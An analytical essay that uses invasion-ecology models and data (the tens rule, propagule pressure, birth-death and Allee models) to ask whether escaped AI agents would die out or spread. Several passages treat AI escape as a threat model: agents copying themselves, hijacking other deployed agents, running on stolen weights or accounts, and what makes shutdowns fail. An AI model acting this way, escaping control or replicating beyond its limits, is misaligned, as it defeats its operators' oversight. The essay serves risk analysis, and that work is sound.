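# Invasive species and escaped AI agents: why most introductions fail and a few take over

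## How an introduction becomes an invasion

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species, on purpose or by accident, to a region where it did not live before. Most of these introduced populations die out, according to *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, which draws on records of 832 bird introductions worldwide. A few multiply until they dominate the new region. Invasion ecologists study why the outcomes differ so much. The same question arises for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If some escape their operators' control, would they mostly disappear, as most introduced bird populations do, or could a few take over?

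*A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues, 2024) links 34 of 39 major hypotheses about biological invasions to the question of what makes newcomers succeed. Four explanations matter most here. One is that failure is the norm, and a rule of thumb called the tens rule puts the odds of passing each stage of invasion at about one in ten. The others stress the number of individuals released (propagule pressure), the absence of the newcomer's old enemies (enemy release), and the resistance of the species already present.

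### From transport to spread

Transport takes individuals out of their native range. Introduction is their release or escape in the new place. Establishment comes when the population sustains itself without new arrivals, and spread is its expansion well beyond the point of introduction. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* summarises a framework that Blackburn and colleagues proposed in 2011, in which each stage has its barriers: geography, captivity, survival, reproduction, dispersal and the environment.

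The thresholds for the later stages are imprecise. Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, count a mammal as established once an introduced population has lasted at least as long as the species' maximum lifespan. By then the founders are dead, so the remaining animals must have been born there or arrived later. Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025), in *The spread of non‐native species*, find no widely accepted threshold for spread. They also distinguish spread from dispersal, since seeds or animals can reach many places and survive in none of them. Definitions of "invasive" differ too. Musseau and colleagues explain that the Convention on Biological Diversity reserves the word for species that threaten biodiversity, while other definitions don't require harm. Here it means established and spreading, with or without harm.

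The red fox in Australia passed every stage. *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes* reports that colonists shipped foxes from the United Kingdom to the Geelong area of Victoria for hunting, and released between the high tens and the low hundreds on at least five occasions between 1845 and 1873. The foxes established themselves in the nearby Werribee district between 1874 and 1878. They then spread west at about 20 kilometres a year and north-east at about 30, and crossed into Western Australia by around 1924. Australia now has more than 7.2 million foxes. They took nearly thirty years from the first release to establish themselves, so an observer in 1870 could reasonably have concluded that the introduction had failed.

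The Japanese quail got through only two stages. *The Introduction of the Japanese Quail (Coturnix coturnix japonica) in Indiana* (Kirkpatrick) describes how Missouri's conservation department arranged for other states and private buyers to purchase breeding stock from a game farm. The hope in Indiana was that the bird would use habitat unsuitable for native species. State programmes released more than 200,000 quail in 1957 alone. *Failure to Establish Feral Coturnix Quail Populations in Arkansas* (James, 1972) reports that 1,633 birds were released at three sites in that state between April 1957 and February 1958. Some survived longer than others, especially those released in autumn where there were many fallow fields, but no population established itself.

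At most a few hundred foxes were enough to start an invasion, while 1,633 quail were not. Outcomes can also differ for the same species on the same continent. Domestic rabbits came to Australia with the first European settlers in 1788 but spread only locally. The continent-wide invasion followed the arrival of a small group of wild rabbits from Britain in 1859, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*.

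### What to count when the population is software

A deviant agent population is a group of AI agents that act outside the limits their developers or operators set, and whose number can change through copying, recruitment or new arrivals. Counting such a population requires some decisions that counting foxes does not.

The individual is one running agent, with its own memory, access to tools and sequence of actions. The model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, are not an individual, because a copy on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it, and a single file can be used to run thousands of agents at once.

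A birth occurs when a new agent appears outside the limits and can keep running if its parent stops. This excludes helper processes that an agent launches for a short task and that end when the agent does. A death occurs when an agent permanently stops operating outside the limits, for example because an administrator kills the process, a provider closes the account, or the money for computing runs out. It also counts as a death when the operator brings the agent back under control, because the population loses a member even though the program still runs.

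An agent's habitat is whatever lets it keep running: processors, storage, a network connection, working accounts, and a way to pay for these or avoid paying. If an agent's model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can remove that habitat within hours, but an agent with its own copy of the weights can run on any machine that is powerful enough.

The number of deviant agents can rise in three ways:

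- **Copying.** An agent starts another agent, on the same machine or elsewhere, and the new one can outlast it.
- **Recruitment.** An agent persuades or hijacks an agent that somebody else deployed for ordinary work. The number of agents in the world stays the same, while the number outside their limits goes up by one. This is closer to infection than to birth.
- **New arrivals.** Further agents leave their limits independently of those already out, as when another ship unloads another crate of quail.

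Copying and recruitment both count toward the population's birth rate because they scale with the number of deviant agents already active. At least while machines and recruits are plentiful, twice as many agents can make twice as many copies and approach twice as many recruits. New arrivals depend instead on how many agents people deploy and how well those agents are contained, so arrivals would continue even if the existing population fell to zero.

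This difference matters because arrivals alone can sustain a failing population. Ecologists call a population a sink if it loses more members than it produces and persists only through immigration. Suppose that each agent produces 0.9 new ones per month and that agents die at a rate of 1.0 per month. Without new arrivals, the population shrinks by about a tenth each month. If 50 more agents escape every month, the population settles around 50 / (1.0 − 0.9) = 500, a number that might look alarming. If the escapes stop, it halves in about seven months and keeps shrinking. An observer cannot tell from a headcount whether the 500 agents are replacing themselves. A rising headcount would not show this either, since better reporting or more careless deployment would also raise it. The observer has to compare the rate at which existing agents produce new ones with the rate at which agents are lost.

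### The birth-death model

Blackburn's framework marks the point at which an introduction fails, but *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* points out that it describes no mechanism for getting from one stage to the next. A simple probability model provides one for the step from introduction to establishment. Chance births and deaths average out in a large population, but a run of bad luck can wipe out a population of three even when conditions are good.

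Let each individual reproduce at rate *b* and die at rate *d*. The next event in a founder's life is then a birth with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*) and its death with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*). Write *q* for the chance that the line of a single founder eventually dies out. If the founder dies first, the line is finished. If it reproduces first, there are two individuals, and both of their lines must fail, which happens with probability *q*². Hence

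*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)] × *q*²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*. When *b* is no greater than *d*, the second is not a probability below one, so extinction is certain. When *b* exceeds *d*, the first would mean that even an enormous growing population must die out. Geritz (2011), in *Stochastic Population Models*, rejects that as unreasonable and arrives at *d*/*b* for one founder and (*d*/*b*)^*N* for *N* of them. The chance of establishment is therefore

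**1 − (*d*/*b*)^*N***

Epidemiologists use the same expression. R₀ is the average number of people one case infects, and *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives the chance that a single case starts a major epidemic as 1 − 1/R₀. In the birth-death model, R₀ corresponds to *b*/*d*, which is the average number of offspring an individual leaves in its lifetime. For software, it corresponds to the average number of agents that one deviant agent adds by copying itself or recruiting others before it is shut down.

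If *b* = 1.1 and *d* = 1.0, each individual leaves 1.1 successors on average, but a lone founder still has only about a 9% chance of establishing a lasting population. Ten founders have a 61% chance, and a hundred have more than 99.9%. Halving the death rate raises the lone founder's chance to about 55%, which is between the chances for eight and nine founders at the original death rate.

| Birth rate *b* | Death rate *d* | 1 founder | 10 founders | 100 founders |
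|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 9% | 61% | 99.99% |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 55% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula therefore includes all the rival explanations. The number of founders is the exponent *N*. Predators, parasites and diseases raise *d*, so a newcomer that leaves them behind has a lower *d*. Resident competitors can lower *b*. Palamara, Carrara and colleagues (2016) model an introduction of this kind in *The effects of demographic stochasticity and parameter uncertainty on predicting the establishment*. In the worked example, a 10% reduction takes *b* from 1.1 to 0.99, just below the death rate (bottom row of the table). More founders make a population less likely to die out through bad luck, but once *b* is below *d*, no number of founders is enough, because individuals on average don't replace themselves.

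A lone founder's chance of establishing a population depends on the ratio of *b* to *d*, so the growth rate *b* − *d* can mislead. A population with *b* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1 grows on average exactly as fast as one with *b* = 1.1 and *d* = 1.0, but its founder has a 50% chance instead of 9% because far fewer deaths occur along the way. Agents that copy themselves rapidly and lose almost as many copies to shutdowns would be less likely to establish than agents with the same growth rate that copy themselves slowly and lose few copies.

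### Where the formula breaks

The formula assumes that the founders' fates are independent, that the two rates stay constant, and that individuals do no worse when the population is small (no Allee effect).

If founders all live or die together, I would expect the assumption that they survive independently to fail first. The dung beetles that Australian government scientists released between 1969 and 1984 show how this happens.

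In *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, Duncan (2016) fitted an equivalent formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, in which *p* is the chance that one founder leaves a surviving line. It worked reasonably well for the beetle *Onitis alexis*. The average *p* was 0.0019, which gives a release of 60 beetles about an 11% chance of success and a release of 2,000 about 98%, and larger releases did succeed more often. For *Onthophagus gazella*, release size explained almost nothing, although releases ranged from 53 beetles to 7,380. The outcome depended on climate instead. All 37 releases failed where the wettest quarter of the year averaged below 15 degrees, and all 172 succeeded where it averaged above 25. Every beetle in a release faced the same weather, so releasing a thousand was little more than a single trial of the site.

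Copies of one AI agent could be even more likely to fail together. If they all depend on one stolen password or one provider, a single shutdown stops them all. If such a shutdown has a 30% chance of happening before the copies are established, the chance of establishment cannot exceed 70%, whether there are ten copies or ten million.

Constant rates are a fair approximation only while the population is small. Births slow down as a habitat fills up, and every population in a bounded habitat eventually dies out, sooner if there is less room. In one of Geritz's examples, with 20 living sites, the expected time to extinction is 66 time units. *Bet-hedging against demographic fluctuations* (2017) notes that the rate of such late extinctions becomes exponentially small as the habitat's capacity grows. "Establishment" in the formula therefore means surviving the dangerous early period, and an established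 population can still die out later.

Drake and Lodge (2006), in *Allee Effects, Propagule Pressure and the Probability of Establishment*, found that with an Allee effect, the curve linking founder numbers to the chance of establishment can take a variety of shapes. Geritz gives a case in which deaths outpace births at one or two individuals and births outpace deaths from three to nine. At those rates, a lone founder's line has about a 22% chance of reaching three. Under the simple formula, a hundred founders have the same overall chance whether they arrive together or one at a time, each after the last line has died out. With an Allee effect, their chance is lower if they arrive one at a time, because each founder's line has to reach the threshold on its own.

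## The view that failure is the norm: the tens rule

A species' introduction can fail at any of several stages, so even someone who knew nothing about the species might expect it to fail. Under the tens rule, about 10% of the species that people transport beyond their native range get into the wild, about 10% of those establish themselves, and about 10% of the established species become invasive or become pests. The ecologists Williamson and Brown proposed the rule in 1986 in an analysis of British invasions. Williamson restated it in 1996 in his book *Biological Invasions* and in a paper with Fitter.

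Williamson meant the 10% as an approximation. He suggested a range of 5% to 20% for each step, based partly on confidence intervals, according to Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*. The evidence behind the rule was thin. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, trace the original analysis to small groups of plant species in Great Britain and Australia. No theory of invasion yields the 10% figure either. Jeschke and Pyšek, in a chapter of Jeschke and Heger's *Invasion Biology* (2018), think the rule's proponents picked it because they expected most species to fail.

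If the rule is right, one in 100 species that get into the wild becomes invasive, and one in 1,000 of those transported. But Williamson's range for each step is 5% to 20%, and the uncertainty compounds over the three steps. At 5% per step, one transported species in 8,000 becomes invasive. At 20%, it is one in 125, which is 64 times as many.

Jeschke (2011), in *What we know and don't know about invasive vertebrates in Europe*, points out that policymakers deciding whether to pay for border controls need to know what fraction of introduced species will become invasive, because their cost-benefit models depend on it. Biologists have also applied the tens rule to genetically modified organisms.

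The idea that most introductions fail has more support than the 10% figure. The ecologist Ricciardi writes that most introduced species fail to establish sustainable populations, and that many of those that do establish have no strong impact. Both claims could be true even if the success rate is not close to 10%.

### Tests on vertebrates

Jeschke and Strayer tested the rule in 2005 on birds, mammals and freshwater fish that people had moved between Europe and North America from the 15th to the 20th century. They chose vertebrates because people often introduced them on purpose, which left better historical records. They called a species invasive if it had established and spread, whether or not it did harm. According to *Undesirable Expatriates*, a summary from the Cary Institute, where both worked, an introduced vertebrate had a 25% chance of becoming invasive. Most risk assessments used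 a figure of 1%. Two successive steps with a 50% chance of success each would give a 25% chance overall.

Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, then looked at mammal and bird introductions worldwide. Both groups succeeded much more often than the rule predicts, and mammals succeeded more often than birds. According to a blog post on the study, *Mammals better invaders than birds*, 79% of introduced mammal species established themselves, and 63% of those became invasive. About half of all introduced mammal species therefore became invasive, which is fifty times the 1% that the rule implies.

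### Six hypotheses compared

In a 2012 review, Jeschke and colleagues compared the tens rule with five other hypotheses. They searched the literature in early 2010, screened more than 3,500 articles and found 371 empirical tests. Of these, 74 concerned the tens rule. Seven covered the step from transport into the wild, 50 the step to establishment, and 17 the step from establishment to spread or pest status.

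They divided the hypotheses into narrower ones and scored every test against the same criteria as supporting, questioning or undecided. They did this rather than accept each study's own conclusion because two researchers with similar data can reach opposite conclusions if they have different versions of a hypothesis in mind. For example, a study counted as support for biotic resistance if its data showed, with statistical backing, that newcomers established less often where there were more native species. For the tens rule, a success rate between 5% and 20% counted as support and a rate above 25% counted against it. Rates below 5% or between 20% and 25% were scored as undecided.

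| Hypothesis | Claim | Tests | Share in support | Fall in support, early to recent tests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasional meltdown | Invaders make it easier for further invaders to succeed | 30 | 77% | 41 |
| Novel weapons | Invaders have a trait, such as a toxin, that is new to the residents and harms them | 23 | 74% | 25 |
| Enemy release | Invaders succeed because their enemies are absent | 106 | 54% | 10 |
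| Biotic resistance | Diverse ecosystems resist invaders better | 129 | 29% | 5 |
| Tens rule | About 10% of species pass each step | 74 | 28% | 10 |
| Island susceptibility | Invaders establish and do damage more easily on islands | 9 | 11% | 25 |

The tens rule ranked second to last, with support from 28% of its tests. A success rate of 2% would have counted only as undecided, so every test that counted against the rule found a rate higher than the rule predicts. The rule therefore seems to underestimate success rates, which matters more for risk assessment than its rank.

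The ranking deserves some caution. To support the tens rule, a test has to produce a number inside a fixed band, while a test of biotic resistance only has to find a difference in the right direction. The review also counted tests without weighting them by size, and all 23 tests of novel weapons concerned land plants. On the other hand, Jeschke and colleagues note that the tens rule did no better than the others even though it only describes a pattern and doesn't try to explain it.

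They also compared the earlier half of the tests of each hypothesis with the later half. Support fell for all six, and the decline was statistically significant across the six together, but some of the individual samples were small, so the differences between hypotheses may not mean much. Researchers in medicine and psychology call this pattern the decline effect. One possible cause is publication bias, since evidence for a new hypothesis is interesting enough to publish, while evidence against it becomes interesting only once the hypothesis is well known. Another is that researchers first notice a pattern in organisms where it is especially strong and test it on others later. Jeschke and colleagues did not determine the cause. The second would fit the tens rule, which started with plants and was later applied to vertebrates. In their data, tests on plants and invertebrates supported the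 rule more often than tests on vertebrates.

### What the averages look like

To measure how far off the tens rule is, rather than just score tests as for or against it, Jeschke and Pyšek enlarged the dataset to 102 tests from 65 publications and estimated average success rates. More than 40% of introduced species established themselves, and more than 30% of established species spread. Multiplying these rates gives at least 12% of introduced species becoming invasive, compared with 1% under the tens rule. Jeschke and Pyšek had too few studies of the earlier step, from transport into the wild, to say much about it.

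The average success rate per step was 24% for plants, 23% for invertebrates and 51% for vertebrates. Jeschke and Pyšek propose replacing the tens rule with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for other organisms, which give success rates of 25% and about 6% over two steps. They acknowledge that the new rules, like the old one, have no theory behind them. They also treat harm separately from spread, because some species, such as parasites, can do damage as soon as they arrive. About 16% of introduced species had a significant harmful impact, compared with 1% under the tens rule.

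The tens rule seems to fit plants, the group it came from, better. Pfadenhauer and Bradley compiled data on 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plant species, counting a plant as invasive if it had negative impacts. On average, 17% of established plants were invasive at the scale of a country, within Williamson's range, and 25% were at the scale of a continent. In environments with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species, the rate ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%. It was higher on islands than on mainlands, and higher in the tropics, which many ecologists had thought resistant to invasion.

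The measured success rate depends on the area and period studied, which is a problem for any fixed percentage. In Jeschke and Pyšek's comparison of Liechtenstein with the United States, a species introduced many times to both is more likely to find somewhere suitable in the larger country. If a species fails in the 1990s and a later introduction succeeds, the success rate goes up although the species is the same. To test the tens rule, a researcher has to choose an area and a period, because the rule doesn't specify them.

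### Deliberate releases

People who introduce a species on purpose usually try to make it succeed. In weed biocontrol, they find a natural enemy of the weed, often an insect, test which plants it attacks, then rear and release it. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza (2014) report 1,120 releases of 365 species against 133 weeds during the 20th century, about three releases per species.

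Biocontrol agents succeed much more often than the tens rule would suggest. Colautti (2004) puts the share that fail to control their hosts at roughly 40% to 80%, so 20% to 60% succeed. To control its host, an agent normally has to establish itself and then become common enough to hold down another species, which is arguably closer to becoming a pest than to merely surviving. Under the tens rule, only 1% of introduced species would become pests.

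Suckling and Sforza updated the total to 512 agents and found that only four, or 0.8%, had reduced populations of plants other than the target. Careful selection probably explains much of this low rate, since biologists now test agents for their effects on other plants. Two of the four were deliberately released in 1969 and 1974, when safety standards were lower, in the places where they later did harm. So the same group of species can have a success rate of 20% to 60% and a harm rate below 1%, and a figure for "invasion success" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it counts.

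Biocontrol releases are also a poor sample of introductions in general. They show what happens when people choose a species to suit its destination and try repeatedly, whereas most stowaways on a ship get no such help. (Biocontrol also bears on whether natural enemies can hold a population down, which is a separate question from its success rate.)

### The failures nobody recorded

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and the attempts are usually harder to count. An insect that arrives in a shipment of fruit and dies the same week leaves no record. Jeschke and Pyšek acknowledge that researchers often don't know how many introduced species failed, and that the best records are for mammals and birds.

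Defenders of the tens rule can reasonably reply that unrecorded failures make the establishment rate look higher than it is. Suppose the records for some group show 100 introduced species, 40 of which established themselves. If another 300 species arrived and failed without anyone noticing, the true rate is 40 out of 400, or 10%. For insects or fungi, three unnoticed failures per recorded introduction seems quite plausible.

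Unrecorded failures are a much less plausible explanation for the high establishment rate of mammals. Lowering that rate from 79% to 10% would require 690 unrecorded failures for every 100 recorded species, and people tend to notice when someone releases animals such as deer. The evidence against the tens rule is therefore most convincing for vertebrates, although the vertebrates that people chose to move may have been unusually likely to succeed.

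Some records include the species that never escaped. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* (Liang, Walther and Shieh, 2017) lists 283 exotic bird species that people had transported to Taiwan. Observers recorded 95 of them (34%) in the wild, and 36 of those bred there. These 36 are 13% of the imported species, which is not far from 10%, but 38% of the escaped species, so the success rate depends on whether one counts from imports or from escapes. A single record of young birds leaving the nest was enough to count as breeding, so some of the 36 might not meet the lifespan standard that Capellini and colleagues apply to mammals.

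However, unrecorded introductions can include surviving populations as well as failed ones, so correcting for missing records does not necessarily lower the success rate. Until 2007, the published records for Spain and Portugal contained one introduced land flatworm. Then members of the public began sending in specimens, and researchers searched garden centres and plant nurseries. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* (Álvarez-Presas, Mateos and colleagues, 2014) reports at least ten species.

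Researchers also have to decide whether to count species or releases. Starlings are now abundant throughout the United States, so in a count of species they are a success. But a release of 35 pairs around Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892 evidently failed, according to *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*. The first accepted record of a starling in Oregon dates from 1943, although one contemporary account described the released birds as increasing "remarkably well". The same paper counts 21 failures among nine species that succeeded at some sites and failed at others. A species needs only one successful release to count as established, so the success rate per species will normally be higher than the rate per release.

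### A low rate with many attempts

That last point has a consequence for risk. Duncan's formula for dung beetles also works with separate attempts in place of founders. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

Under the tens rule, the estimated probability that a transported species becomes invasive is *p* = 0.001. At that rate, the chance of at least one invasion is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. Whether a 99.9% failure rate makes an invasion unlikely therefore depends on how many attempts there are.

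The chance of at least one invasion also depends heavily on *p*. After 1,000 attempts, it is 12% at the lower end of Williamson's range and more than 99.9% at the upper end, so a government can't use the rule to decide which of these to prepare for.

About 17 to 20 new species, many of them insects, establish themselves in Hawaii every year, according to *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*. If one introduced species in ten establishes itself, about 170 to 200 must get into the wild each year, and if one in four does, about 68 to 80 must. Hawaii gains the same number of species either way, so knowing the success rate would mainly help officials estimate how many arrivals they are missing.

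A long record of failures is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. If 1,000 attempts have all failed, the true *p* could still be as high as 0.003, since at that rate all 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time. The next 1,000 attempts would then have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The calculation can overstate the risk if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, as the releases of the dung beetle *Onthophagus gazella* did. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a region is unsuitable for every arrival, and that otherwise each arrival succeeds with probability 0.002. The average *p* is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 43% instead of 63%.

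One success can also do enormous damage, so even a 0.8% rate of harm could include the loss of a species. Jeschke and Pyšek give the example of an invasive lineage of the chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which threatens many amphibian species worldwide. The cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* is one of the four biocontrol agents that harmed other plants. After its release in the Caribbean it reached Florida, where Suckling and Sforza judge that it may be having a massive impact on a native cactus.

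### A law, an average or a rough prior

The tens rule isn't a law of invasion, because it doesn't hold across different organisms and places. It isn't a good average either, except perhaps for the share of established plants that become harmful within a country. It also assigns the same percentage to steps that may have different causes. For example, Fertakos and Bradley (2024) conclude in *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion* that a plant's introduction history affects whether it establishes but not whether it becomes invasive.

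The rule is easier to defend as a prior, a starting guess to revise as evidence comes in, but it should be given little weight. Suppose we give it the weight of ten past introductions, one of which succeeded. Adding the 95 bird species that escaped in Taiwan, of which 36 bred, raises the estimate from 10% to 35%. Information about the species can help more than any general rate. Liang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a bird would breed in Taiwan was the number of other countries it had already invaded.

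Escaped AI agents have no comparable history of introductions, and a figure from British and Australian plants is very weak evidence about them. The arithmetic of repeated attempts does apply to them, but using it requires a count of failed escapes, including unreported ones.

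## The view that numbers decide: propagule pressure

Propagules are the seeds, eggs, larvae or adults that can found a population, and propagule pressure is the total number of them introduced. In *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion*, Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2005) proposed that propagule pressure is key to explaining why some introduced populations establish themselves and others fail. Few other factors had explained invasions consistently.

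In 2006 Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac called propagule pressure a "null model for biological invasions". A null model is the explanation researchers should rule out before accepting a more interesting one. If large-brained birds establish more often than others, for example, researchers should first check whether people released more of them. Ricciardi, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Expanding the Propagule Pressure Concept to Understand the Impact of Biological Invasions*, go further and call propagule pressure the most important determinant of establishment. There is very good evidence that more founders help, but much weaker evidence that founder numbers matter more than the species or the place.

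### Four hazards of small populations

Ricciardi and colleagues list four reasons why small populations are more likely to die out. The simplest is a run of chance deaths, which the birth-death formula already covers.

Bad years affect every founder at once, as an unsuitable climate did in some of the dung beetle releases. Simberloff (2009) therefore argues in *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* that larger releases mainly protect against chance deaths and more frequent releases mainly against bad years.

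Inbreeding takes longer to cause harm. The descendants of a few founders soon have only relatives to mate with, and harmful mutations that were hidden in the founders begin to show. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* gives this as a possible reason why planned introductions often fail even at carefully chosen sites. But low genetic diversity doesn't always hurt. Argentine ants in California have so little of it that neighbouring ants rarely fight, and Ricciardi and colleagues report that this let them form dense colonies that replaced native species.

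The fourth hazard is the Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when there are few others around. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar* lists several causes: animals fail to find mates, forage less efficiently, or are too few to satiate their predators. Founders also tend to spread out after a release, so a population can be sparser than you would expect from the number released. A program that copies itself needs no mate, so an Allee effect among escaped AI agents would have to come from something else, such as a task that requires several agents at once.

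### A growth equation with a threshold

A strong Allee effect creates a critical population size, below which a population shrinks on average. Wittmann, Gabriel and Metzler (2013), in *Genetic diversity in introduced populations with Allee effect*, use this equation for the expected size of the next generation:

**expected *N* next generation = *N* × exp[*r*(1 − *N*/*K*)(1 − *a*/*N*)]**

Here *N* is the current population, *K* is the number the habitat can support, *r* sets the speed of growth, and *a* is the critical size. When *N* is below *a*, the last bracket is negative and the population is expected to shrink. Wittmann and colleagues mostly set *a* at 50 and *K* at 1,000. With those values and *r* at 0.1, on average a population of 10 falls to 6.7, one of 25 falls to 22.7, and one of 100 grows to 104.6.

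These are averages. In the full model the actual number varies at random around them, so a population of 25 can still grow past 50 by chance. Those that do tend to have grown very fast while they were small, because the slow ones died out. An ecologist who looked only at successful invasions could therefore miss the threshold.

A threshold also changes the formula for independent founders, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, developed a version that allows for Allee effects, which the National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk* sets out as follows:

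**chance of establishment = 1 − exp(−*αN*^*c*)**

When *c* is 1, the parameter *α* equals −ln(1 − *p*) and the formula is identical to the old one. When *c* is greater than 1, the curve is S-shaped because the first few founders add very little to the chance, and later ones add much more until it approaches 100%.

Suppose 100 founders have a 63% chance of establishing a population under both versions (*α* = 0.01 with *c* = 1, or *α* = 0.0001 with *c* = 2). Ten founders then have a 9.5% chance if they are independent, but only a 1% chance with the Allee effect. With 200 founders, the chance is higher with the Allee effect, at 98% compared with 86% for independent founders.

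Predators can also produce an S-shaped relationship between the number of founders and the chance of establishment. The National Academies describe a model that Kramer and Drake fitted to laboratory data on the water flea *Daphnia magna*. The chance of establishment rose steeply from the first few founders when there were no predators. The curve became S-shaped as the number of predators increased, because each predator takes a larger share of a small population than of a large one.

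Thresholds could also help people eradicate an invader. If they push its density below the threshold, the remaining animals may die out without further intervention, as *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* explains. Without an Allee effect, they have to remove every animal that could reproduce.

### One large release or many small ones

Propagule pressure combines the size of each release with the number of releases. A thousand AI agents that escape in one incident may have a different chance of establishing themselves than a thousand that escape one at a time in separate incidents.

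Suppose someone divides *N* founders into *n* equal releases, and each release either establishes itself or dies out before the next arrives. Each release then contributes *α*(*N*/*n*)^*c* to the exponent, for a total of *αN*^*c*/*n*^(*c* − 1). If *c* is 1, the total doesn't depend on *n*. If *c* is 2, ten small releases have a tenth of the exponent of one large release. Bad years favor several releases over one, because the outcome of a single release depends on the conditions in one year. The table uses the same values of *α* and *c* as before, and in its last two rows half of all years are bad enough to kill every founder.

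| How 100 founders arrive | Independent founders | With an Allee effect |
|---|---|---|
| One release of 100 | 63% | 63% |
| Ten releases of 10 | 63% | 10% |
| One release of 100, half of years fatal | 32% | 32% |
| Ten releases of 10, half of years fatal | 39% | 5% |

Many small releases are better when founders can manage alone and conditions vary a lot, while one large release is better when founders need each other. Releases close together in time fall between the two, because later arrivals join the survivors of earlier releases.

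Experiments have produced mixed results. In *Parsing propagule pressure*, Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018) founded 842 populations of red flour beetles with 20 beetles each. They introduced all 20 at once, ten in each of two generations, five in each of four, or four in each of five. The researchers used mostly corn flour as food, on which they expected the beetles to increase by about 20% per generation, compared with more than threefold on their usual wheat-based food. By the seventh generation, about 98% of the populations founded in five introductions were alive, against about 80% of those founded in one or two.

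Some of that advantage arose because the populations founded in instalments had received new beetles more recently. When Koontz and colleagues compared all the populations three generations after their last release, the difference between five instalments and one was no longer statistically significant. The later releases still helped. Of the 602 populations that received more than one release, 104 died out at least once and started again when more beetles arrived.

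Sinclair and Arnott got the opposite result with *Hemimysis anomala*, a small shrimp-like crustacean, in 108 outdoor tanks. Single large introductions led to higher numbers and better survival than smaller, more frequent ones. Mating may explain the difference between the two experiments. Koontz and colleagues assumed that their female beetles had mated before they arrived, so one female could start a population. Sinclair and Arnott used only females that were not carrying young, so each had to find a male in a 200-litre tank.

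An earlier experiment by Drake and colleagues with *Daphnia*, which can reproduce without mating, fits this explanation. According to *Ecological and genetic effects of introduced species on their native competitors* (2012), the total number of animals introduced predicted how long populations persisted, and adding release size and frequency as separate factors did not significantly improve the prediction. The formula gives roughly this result when *c* is 1. But Koontz and colleagues point out that Drake's team stopped adding animals once a population had died out, which removed one of the main benefits of repeated releases.

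### More individuals or more species

A ship can release hundreds of species at once in its ballast water. In *The more you introduce the more you get*, Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2009) called the number of species introduced to a place "colonization pressure", because other researchers had been using "propagule pressure" to mean at least three different things. They argue that colonization pressure should be the null hypothesis for differences in the number of exotic species between places or periods. If one island has twice as many exotic bird species as another, people may have brought twice as many species there, and the island need not be any easier to invade.

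The two kinds of pressure can have very different effects. In the independent-founders column above, 1,000 individuals of one species are almost certain to establish a population. If the 1,000 are split evenly among 100 species, each species has only a 9.5% chance, but nine or ten species should succeed on average. With the Allee effect, about one would. Doubling the number of species, with the same number of individuals in each, doubles the expected number of successes, while doubling the number of individuals per species eventually stops helping because a species' chance can't exceed 100%.

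For AI agents, colonization pressure would be the number of different kinds that escape. A hundred different agents would be less likely to fail together than a hundred copies of one.

### What 56 studies found

*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) was the first quantitative review of the evidence. The search found about 3,000 papers, and 56 met the review's criteria. These studies reported 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment, of which 61 were for vertebrates, 25 for invertebrates and ten for plants.

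Cassey and colleagues converted each result into *Zr*, a transformed correlation coefficient that is easier to average across studies and is zero when there is no relationship. The mean *Zr* was 0.47 (95% credible interval 0.34 to 0.59), equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44. That is a clear effect, but many large releases could still fail and many small ones succeed. The effect was positive in every subset they analysed, and they found no sign of publication bias. The effect was weaker in plants than in animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner.

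Eleven of the studies were experiments that reported the outcome for each population. In these, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1, with an interval from 7.0 to 18.5. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect on the chance of success depends on the starting point. If ten founders have a 20% chance, their odds are 0.25. A hundred founders would then have odds of about 2.8, or a 74% chance, and a thousand would have odds of about 31, or a 97% chance. The first tenfold increase adds 54 percentage points and the second adds 23.

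If founders were fully independent and a release of ten had a 20% chance of establishing, a release of a hundred would have an 89% chance. The measured effect is smaller, as expected if the members of a release share some of the same risks. A strong Allee effect would have made it larger. The calculation is only suggestive, because the 20% is an assumption and the 11.1 is an average over quite different animals.

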